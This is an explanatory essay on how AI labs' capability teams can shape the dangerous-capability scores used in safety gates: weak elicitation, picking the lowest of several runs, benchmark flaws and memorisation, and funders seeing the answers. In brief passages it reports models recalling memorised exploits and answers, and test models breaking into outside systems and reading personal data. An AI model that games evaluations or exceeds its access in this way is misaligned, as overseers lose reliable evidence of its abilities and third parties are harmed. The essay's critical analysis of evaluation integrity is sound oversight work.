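# When an AI lab's capability team also supplies the metrics for its safety gates

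## What a safety gate is and who produces the numbers behind it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They run these tests before training a model further, giving it to their own staff or releasing it to the public. A safety gate is a point at which the company must stop a model or add stronger safeguards if it judges the model too dangerous. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the word "gate" for an evaluation that its model Astra had to pass before wide use inside the company.

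A gating metric is a test score or other measurement used to decide whether a model passes a safety gate. The developer usually produces many of these numbers itself. It also employs a capability team, whose job is to make its models more capable, and has commercial reasons to release better models sooner. If the capability team writes, runs or interprets the tests, or answers to the same executive as the people who do, then someone with a stake in the result helps produce or oversees the measurement. How much this matters depends on who carries out each step, from drafting the test to deciding on release.

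### Thresholds and the policies that set them

A company sets the rules for its safety gates in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company has said it will act. GovAI, a research institute, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

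Companies write the thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A gate can apply at any of the stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

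No instrument measures "many well-protected systems" directly, so companies choose tests as stand-ins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes performance levels, fixed in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds", which should be triggered if a model might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment.

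The tests differ a good deal in cost. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes three common types. The cheapest uses standard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to compare a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts believe attackers must acquire before they can cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt most of the steps of an attack, with and without the model. This is too expensive to repeat for every release.

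The company that must pass a safety gate also sets the gate's threshold and can change it. Anthropic brought five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect between February and July 2026. The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August.

### Five roles in one invented test

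Suppose a company has a threshold for models that can break into ordinary business software on their own. It builds a test of 40 tasks. In each task, the model gets a copy of a program with a security flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag". The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had used this format extensively. One advantage is that software can do the scoring. The company wrote down in advance that a model solving 20 or more tasks may have reached the threshold, and its new model solves 17.

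Whether 17 means anything depends first on the choices of the benchmark's writer, who picked the 40 programs, decided how hard the flaws should be, and may or may not have checked whether the solutions were already on the internet. Often the writer also proposes the cut-off. These choices can have a firm basis or a fairly soft one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives a cut-off of 54% for one test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. For a newer test, on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI chose a preliminary cut-off of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that the figure was difficult to set.

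Someone then has to run the test and set up the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, attempts and time. In the invented case, the model had one attempt and one hour per task. With five attempts and a day, it solves 24 tasks, seven more than before. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. The seven missing tasks are an elicitation shortfall, the gap between the score a model gets and the score it could get with the best elicitation. Changing the set-up moves the model from below the line to well above it, without anyone falsifying anything. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The AI Security Institute wrote after its first year of testing that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near a model's ceiling.

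Interpreting the score against the threshold is a separate job that involves discretion. Suppose the model refused three of the 40 tasks because of its safety training. If the interpreter counts refusals as failures, the score is 17. If they count them as successes, on the assumption that a determined attacker would get past the refusals, the score is 20 and the model has reached the cut-off. OpenAI faced this choice on a test of hands-on biological knowledge with a cut-off of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% as tested and 90% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher, more cautious one.

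Even when a measurement is sound, someone has to decide whether it meets the threshold as written. OpenAI describes that step as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If a Google model sets off an alert but the company judges it still far from the dangerous level and the risk acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. That can be reasonable, since alerts sometimes go off too early, but it also means that whoever interprets the result can change the alert threshold after seeing it.

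The results then go to review. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers have dedicated methodology reviewers, who challenge assumptions and look for places where a different approach would have led to a different conclusion. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and makes recommendations on safeguards. Reviewers depend heavily on what people at the earlier stages wrote down. If the report on the invented test gives "17 of 40" but leaves out the single attempt, the reviewer has to think to ask about it.

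Finally, someone decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust need to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The people who decide also have commercial matters to weigh. The Frontier Model Forum lists "the standing to balance competing organizational priorities" among their usual attributes.

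OpenAI went through most of these steps in public with Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early test results and expert assessments left it unable to rule out the Critical level, although nobody had yet shown that the model met the definition. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the score turned out to be doubtful evidence. On one task the model could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory.

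So OpenAI built a new version of the test from recently disclosed flaws, and had its own experts supervise the model as it attacked a real browser and a real operating system. Astra broke into an incompletely protected build of the browser after 29 hours, and into the official release 12 hours later. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only Irregular's results could have argued for a lower rating. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, and it delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened safeguards. People set the rating by weighing uneven evidence, and in this case they were cautious.

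### Conflict of interest and the three overlaps

A person has a conflict of interest when they can influence a result and also stand to gain or lose by it, whether or not they act on that interest. The engineer who gave the model one attempt per task may have done so because the computing budget ran out, or because a launch was due on Thursday and a score of 17 was convenient. Nobody can tell the reason from the score, and even the engineer may not be entirely sure of it.

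Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports bar the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain from having a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. One can check these conditions without judging anyone's character. Anthropic's own "internal subject matter experts", who carry out the assessments and draft the reports, could not meet the standard because Anthropic pays them. The same is true of any employee who tests an employer's product, and it does not imply wrongdoing.

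Capability work and safety work can overlap inside a company in three ways. The simplest is that the same people do both. For example, an engineer who trains the model on security tasks also writes or runs the 40-task test. A company has a decent reason to allow this, since the engineer may know better than anyone how to get the model to perform. But it is probably not the usual arrangement for the main dangerous-capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep assessment teams separate from development teams, although the two often work together to choose which training runs need testing.

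Separate teams may still share a reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion. If the head of the testing team answers to an executive who has promised a launch date, the testers have a conflict of interest even if none of them trains models. All reporting lines in a company meet at the chief executive, if not lower down, so the testers' independence depends on how far up the lines meet and whether the testers can also report elsewhere, for instance to the board.

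The remaining overlap is a shared benchmark, which capability and safety teams can have even if they share no staff or managers. The capability team might adopt the 40-task test as a target and train towards it, or the safety team might borrow a measure that the capability team built to track its own progress. OpenAI's evidence on whether its models could speed up AI research includes a test made from 41 real bugs in its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78.05%, below the cut-off for the High level. It is hard to see where else such realistic material could come from, but using it makes the gating metric a by-product of capability work. Google DeepMind likewise uses general capability benchmarks to help decide whether an updated model needs a fresh assessment.

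### Four kinds of independence

People who call for "independent" testing can mean several things. Independence of staff means the testers are not the people who build the model. Independence of management means nobody in the builders' reporting line sets the testers' work, pay or promotion. Independence of money means the testers' income does not depend on the result or on the developer's goodwill. Independence of method means the testers use their own tasks and harness.

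A tester can have some of these kinds of independence without the others. An internal safety team that reports directly to the board has independent staff and fairly independent management, but the company funds it. A contractor has its own staff and managers but may still rely on the developer for most of its revenue. Anthropic's rules also exclude reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside a company with access to some of its systems, have another combination of the four.

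Method is the easiest of the four to overlook. An evaluator with no ties to the developer who runs the invented test in the company's harness, with one attempt and one hour per task, will still get about 17 and miss the same seven tasks. Anthropic's outside reviewers comment on the company's written risk report, so a reviewer could satisfy every rule about money and personal ties without running any tests. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, writes its own tests in software it built, and it lists the freedom to choose which risks to examine without conflicts of interest as one benefit of outside evaluation.

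The virology results in the Astra report show what a second measurement adds. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote a set of virology questions that OpenAI ran on the model. The model scored 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio ran its own virology test on a pre-release version and got 57.8%, leaving out the questions the model refused. All three scores are far above OpenAI's 31% cut-off, so the differences didn't change the outcome, but they would have if the cut-off had been 60%.

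### How much outsiders can see

The frameworks are public, and the reports that accompany new models contain scores for dozens of tests, often with the cut-offs beside them. Companies seldom disclose which team wrote or ran each test. In the Astra report, OpenAI names its outside contributors, including SecureBio and Irregular, but its account of its own cyber testing refers to "we" and "internal experts at OpenAI". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the officers who may propose changes to it but does not identify the team that writes the tests or the team that runs them.

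Outsiders therefore infer the full overlap from organisation charts, author lists and press reports. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI first named the executive its catastrophic-risk work reports to in August 2026, when it disputed a news story about a reorganisation. Such inferences are rough, because a name on both a capability paper and a safety report shows that the person contributed to both, but not whether they chose the tasks, set the time limit or only fixed a bug in the scoring script.

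## Which way the incentives push a score

Suppose a company's new model has a true score of 62 out of 100 on a hacking test. The staff writing the launch announcement would prefer 65, which would clearly beat a rival's 61. But under the company's frontier safety framework, a model that scores 60 or more on the same test can't launch until it has stronger safeguards, so the people planning the launch would much prefer 58. Knowing that a team has a stake in a score therefore isn't enough to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

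The direction also depends on what the test measures and who benefits from the result. A high score helps the launch if the test measures how many harmful requests a model refuses. Safety staff may gain from a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, since a model over the threshold makes their work more urgent and perhaps better funded. But when a gate would delay a release, most of the financial incentive is to get whichever result lets the model through.

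### What a delay costs

Anthropic's stock-market listing illustrates some of these financial stakes. The company, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price, and fell to around $95 by the afternoon. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. The value of their remaining shares rises or falls with what investors think of the company's next models.

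Investors were already watching for slower growth. Dina reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) links the weak quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with others, and mentions that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, falling behind a competitor slows revenue growth within months.

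Anthropic has about $750 billion in computing commitments, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills also points to the company's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

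Rivals make each delay more expensive. When Anthropic first filed for a listing, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not want to fund two large AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. OpenAI has yet to list. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing and said it was putting safety first, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, and it had cut the amount and valuation it sought in a funding round because investors had shown less interest than it hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Safety concerns and weak investor interest may both have contributed to the delay, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to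 caution.

Competition also affects what companies will promise about pausing. GovAI notes that Anthropic's older policy included a commitment to pause development. In 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote a report proposing a slowdown on the condition that other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that Clark is sincere but says his concern keeps hitting "the same competitive wall". A developer has more to lose from a score of 60 if it expects its rivals to carry on than if it expects everybody to stop.

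Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". Their special shares let them elect most of the board but carry no economic rights. Employees who write, run and interpret the tests aren't disinterested if they own stock like their colleagues. But the trustees usually hear about a release only after executives have decided on it, so the people with the least to gain are far removed from the testing.

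All of this is evidence only of motive. Finding out whether anyone has acted on it requires looking at how companies have chosen and run their tests.

### What a missed danger costs

A company also has reason to want its danger tests to be accurate, since it might not survive if a model that passed the gate caused a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover the harm. That should frighten shareholders, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds its assets and insurance, the victims bear any further losses.

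Investors seem to penalise smaller failures less than one might expect. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read somebody's personal information. The listing still broke the record a few weeks later. Investors may have judged that the harm was slight or that every developer had similar problems.

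Reputation can push a score either way. Nolan's most detailed example of reputational damage is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection as a result. Here the company risked losing business by being too strict for one very large customer.

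Liability can likewise both encourage disclosure and discourage testing. Shareholders can sue a company that sells shares while hiding a known risk, so its lawyers have good reason to disclose a great deal. Anthropic stated that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But a general warning like this satisfies the lawyers without a published score. A plaintiff could also later use a precise, recorded finding of danger in court, which gives a nervous manager a reason not to commission the test.

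Staff can also push back. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment science work agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so this protest came from the capability side. A person's team and shareholding are evidently poor guides to what that person will do. Public resignations embarrass a company, and the prospect of one probably restrains some managers. But staff can only object to what they know about, so someone who sees a single score of 58, and not the other four runs, would have no reason to protest.

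These harms are real, but on balance they influence the decision less than the prospect of a delay. A delay is certain and would affect the people deciding within the quarter, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any given release, may come years later and would mostly harm strangers. The most likely bias is therefore towards clearing the model, though a company can resist it, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra as Critical and delayed parts of its release.

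### Whether danger is good publicity

A common objection is that AI companies should instead want high scores on danger tests, because they like to call their models dangerous to make them sound powerful. The habit goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Clark, then the company's policy director, explained the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous for the public to have. In an article about rising hostility to AI, Fortune (2026) called fear "pretty effective marketing" but allowed that the fear might be justified in the case of Mythos.

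Alarm may sometimes be good for an AI lab's business, but labs don't behave as if it always were. Companies that defend computer networks may well want the model that is best at attacking them, and an announcement that a model is too dangerous to sell gets more coverage than a table of benchmark results. Yet Mowshowitz, who read the Anthropic prospectus closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus has some 90 pages on risk, but much of that is standard legal wording, and his complaint is about emphasis.

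Investors may not like the safety mission much either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. That status could lead some investors to value the shares less, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Public alarm about AI also hurts labs politically. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the public conversation about AI "is not necessarily responsible". Fortune (2026) reported his remarks a week after someone allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The same report included a poll in which 46% of voters had a negative view of AI. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules for keeping any hint of danger out of their advertising, according to research by the historian Richard Popp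 cited in a Fortune (2026) article about Anthropic's chief executive. The comparison is loose, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, while a model that hacks mostly harms people who aren't the lab's customers.

The objection also confuses a public announcement with a safety gate. A company loses little by saying publicly that its model is frighteningly capable, but a score over the threshold can mean months of work on safeguards. The company can easily describe the model as dangerous in a press release and still measure it just below the level that would delay its launch. So even if claims of danger help sell a model, the pressure on a gating metric can still be downward. Such a claim can also be both convenient and true, as the one about Mythos may have been.

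### One model, five runs

The arithmetic shows how little dishonesty this takes. The model discussed earlier has a true score of 62, meaning its average over a very large number of runs with full elicitation. The gate stops any model that scores 60 or more, so it should stop this one. Each run has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

If the team runs the test once and reports the score, the model passes if the error is below −2 points, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average. The probability of that is about 25% (0.2525). If the team instead runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the model fails only if all five scores are 60 or above. The probability of that is 0.7475⁵, or about 0.23, so the model passes about 77% of the time.

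In five draws from a normal distribution, the expected highest and lowest scores are about 1.16 standard deviations above and below the average, or about 65.5 and 58.5 here. The company can put the higher score in its launch announcement and send the lower one to the people responsible for the safety gate, and both would be real results from the same model on the same test.

This can happen without anyone planning it. An engineer may respond to a failing score of 63 by looking for a fault in the harness and running the test again, but accept a passing 59 without checking. If the team allows itself up to five attempts and stops at the first pass, the chance of clearing the model is again 77%, and the final report may describe only the last run.

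Weak elicitation, like selection, is a source of error. Suppose the harness gives the model too little time, so that it scores 4 points lower on average. Its scores now centre on 58, and a single run without selection clears the gate about 75% of the time. Four points is modest compared with an example in Barnett and Thiergart (2024), *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory-handling flaws. When other researchers changed the software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model. If they are right, nobody can work out the size of the shortfall from the scores.

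The obvious remedies do quite different things to the two errors. The table gives the chance that each procedure wrongly clears the model.

| Procedure | Full elicitation | 4-point shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 25% | 75% |
| Lowest of five runs | 77% | 99.9% |
| Average of five runs | 7% | 93% |
| Two teams, one run each, both must clear it | 6% | 56% |

Averaging five runs works very well with a good harness, but it makes things worse if the harness measures the wrong quantity. Averaging reduces the random error that would sometimes have pushed the score back over the threshold.

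The more a second team's methods differ from the first's, the more it helps. If both teams elicit the model fully, both wrongly clear it about 6% of the time. That figure rises to about 19% if one team uses the faulty harness and to 56% if both do, which is more than twice the error rate of a single honest run with a good harness.

If the first team uses the faulty harness and also reports the lowest of five scores, it will clear the model almost every time. If honest outsiders must also clear the model, and they do one run in the company's harness, the chance of a wrong clearance falls from 99.9% to about 75%. If those outsiders instead have the time and tools to elicit the model fully, the chance falls to 25%. Outsiders who use the company's harness remove the selection but keep the shared error, which is the larger of the two problems in this example.

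A developer could fairly object that requiring two clearances wrongly stops more models. A model with a true score of 58 should pass, but one honest run stops it about 25% of the time, and the two-team rule stops it 44% of the time. The example also assumes that errors are independent between runs. In practice, runs often share the same tasks, and if those tasks suit the model badly, every run will score too low. Shared tasks reduce the benefit of picking the lowest run, but they also make a second team that uses them less useful.

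### What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied what happens when one person has two jobs, and whether opposed jobs should go to different people. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer sees only noisy signs of that effort and bases pay on them. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, paying more for measured performance on some draws effort away from the others. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, or to split the work, putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones.

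Capability work is much easier to measure than careful elicitation. Launches have dates and benchmarks produce scores, but a tester who searched thoroughly and found nothing submits the same report as one who barely looked. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis predicts that people who do both jobs and earn bonuses for launches will neglect elicitation, even if they never alter a result. It also supports using separate testers whose pay doesn't depend on launch dates.

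Two of Holmström and Milgrom's assumptions fit AI companies badly. The first is that the employer wants both tasks done well. An executive who wants to release a model quickly may not mind cursory elicitation, particularly when outsiders would bear much of the harm. The second is that the two tasks compete. Elicitation uses many of the same skills as capability work, and Holmström and Milgrom recognise that rewarding one task can improve another when the two are complementary. Separating the jobs could then increase the elicitation shortfall even as it reduces the temptation to hide results. It also leaves the incentive from stock in place, because people in both jobs still receive shares in the same company.

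In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask when a decision-maker should hear from two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. In their model, there is evidence to find for each of two opposed causes, finding it takes effort, and investigators' rewards depend on the decision. If one investigator finds evidence for both causes, the decision is the same as if they had found none, so it is difficult or expensive to pay one person to search hard for both. Two advocates avoid this problem because each gains when their own cause wins.

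To apply the idea to a safety gate, a company would reward one team for showing that a model has crossed the threshold and another for arguing that it is ready. The company would no longer need a tester with no stake in the result, who would be hard to find among its own employees. Each team would also have a reason to look for runs that the other left out.

This depends on the two teams being reasonably evenly matched and the judge having no stake in the result. At most AI companies, the judge is an executive with a product to sell. Members of the team arguing that the model is dangerous may also lose money by winning if they own shares in the company. A successful break-in proves that the model can do it, but a failed one doesn't rule out success with a better harness. Even so, if the team finds nothing, the company usually approves release by default. The team therefore needs at least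 as much computing time and access to the model as the people who want to ship it, and preferably its own harness.

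## How the choice and running of a benchmark shape the result

AI companies sometimes use the same benchmark to advertise a model and to judge how dangerous it is. Programming tests suit both purposes because customers pay for a model that can fix software by itself, and such a model might also speed up AI research or work unsupervised on something harmful.

Before anyone compares a benchmark score with a cut-off, people have chosen the tasks, the model version, the harness and the number of attempts, and decided how to treat cheating and when to stop testing. Most of these choices have no single right answer, and several have changed published scores by a factor of two or more.

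### SWE-bench Verified and its two uses

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and breaks nothing else.

OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its frontier safety framework, which treated the ability to do software engineering without help as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. Its staff found some tasks that were nearly impossible to pass. In one, the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the problem report never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers then reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It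 worked with the benchmark's creators to release a set of 500 tasks.

The same model, OpenAI's then-current GPT-4o, solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the original. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come simply from keeping the easy tasks, although the new set did have a smaller share of long ones. OpenAI had reason to prefer the higher score whether it wanted a fairer test, a more cautious safety assessment or a better-looking product. The increase is therefore not evidence of bias, but it does show that whoever selects the tasks can double a score.

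OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark still became a standard figure in launch announcements across the industry. By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test had reached a limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

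OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google had memorised some of the benchmark material. For some tasks, they could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

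Memorised answers raise a score and unfair tests lower it. At a safety gate, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error. The 82 flawed tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%. If a company had set its cut-off at 90%, even an extremely capable model might never have reached it without having memorised some of the answers.

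A benchmark score supports a verdict of "below threshold" only if a model above the threshold would have scored noticeably higher. Near the top of a test's range, good and excellent models get almost the same score, so the lab needs a harder test or some other kind of evidence. As scores level off from one model to the next, progress can also appear to be slowing.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a score of 80.3% must include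 at least ten points from broken ones.

OpenAI had good reasons for retiring SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, also labels the test "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*. But a developer that can retire a test could also drop one whose results have begun to raise safety concerns, or keep a broken one that holds scores down. Running the old and new tests side by side for a few releases would let outsiders see whether the switch had changed the safety conclusion.

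OpenAI built two other benchmarks relevant to both research ability and risk, and they leave room for discretion in different places. MLE-bench, from 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Software can compare the AI's entry with the human ones, so the scoring is fairly objective, but people have widely discussed the winning solutions online. PaperBench, from 2025, asks a model to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Another language model grades the attempt against a detailed rubric, so the score depends much more on how the rubric divides credit and how strict the grader is.

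### Who pays for a test and who sees the answers

A benchmark's creators can keep the answers secret to prevent memorisation. Epoch AI did this with most of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

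According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch would hold back for independent checks. Epoch was still finalising those 50 when it published this explanation, after the o3 announcement. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. In the comments on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch employee wrote that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell them.

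None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but outsiders couldn't rule it out from the score, and for the first weeks they didn't know they had reason to try. FrontierMath measures general ability, not danger, but a company could commission a danger test on the same terms.

Training towards a danger test raises the score, which by itself errs on the side of caution, but it also lets the company argue that a high score reflects memory rather than ability. That argument may be true, as it partly was for SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders who can't see the training data have no good way to check it.

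In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which still carries a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Keeping the answers secret had evidently not ensured that they were correct. In September Epoch launched a separate benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Its 68 problems had no known solutions when Epoch chose them, so there were none for a developer to see. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is to have a model look for undiscovered flaws in real software, as OpenAI did when Astra attacked a browser.

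### Which version of the model, in which harness

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch independently ran FrontierMath on it. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored about 10%, compared with OpenAI's figure of over 25%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible explanations for the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch's. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or given the model more computing time. It also tested on 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

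The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, according to the nonprofit's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released o3 was adapted for chat and other products, and it had less computing time for each question than the December preview. On the first version of the puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one.

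OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that the released model hadn't trained on it directly. So the model version, its computing time and its exposure to the dataset all changed between the two scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed to the fall in score, and a reader who saw only two scores labelled "o3" wouldn't know about the changes.

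In this case, the higher score came from a model that customers couldn't get. The reverse is more worrying at a safety gate, where a company might test a model with little compute and later sell it with more. Even if the company changes nothing after release, users can raise the model's performance above what the company measured by building a better harness.

### How many versions the company tries

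Developers often finish training with several versions of a model, each slightly better at different things, and can test them all before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies like to quote.

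Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the ranking site before it launched its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two copies of a small model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

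Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it picks the best of 27 scores. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test several versions if there is capacity.

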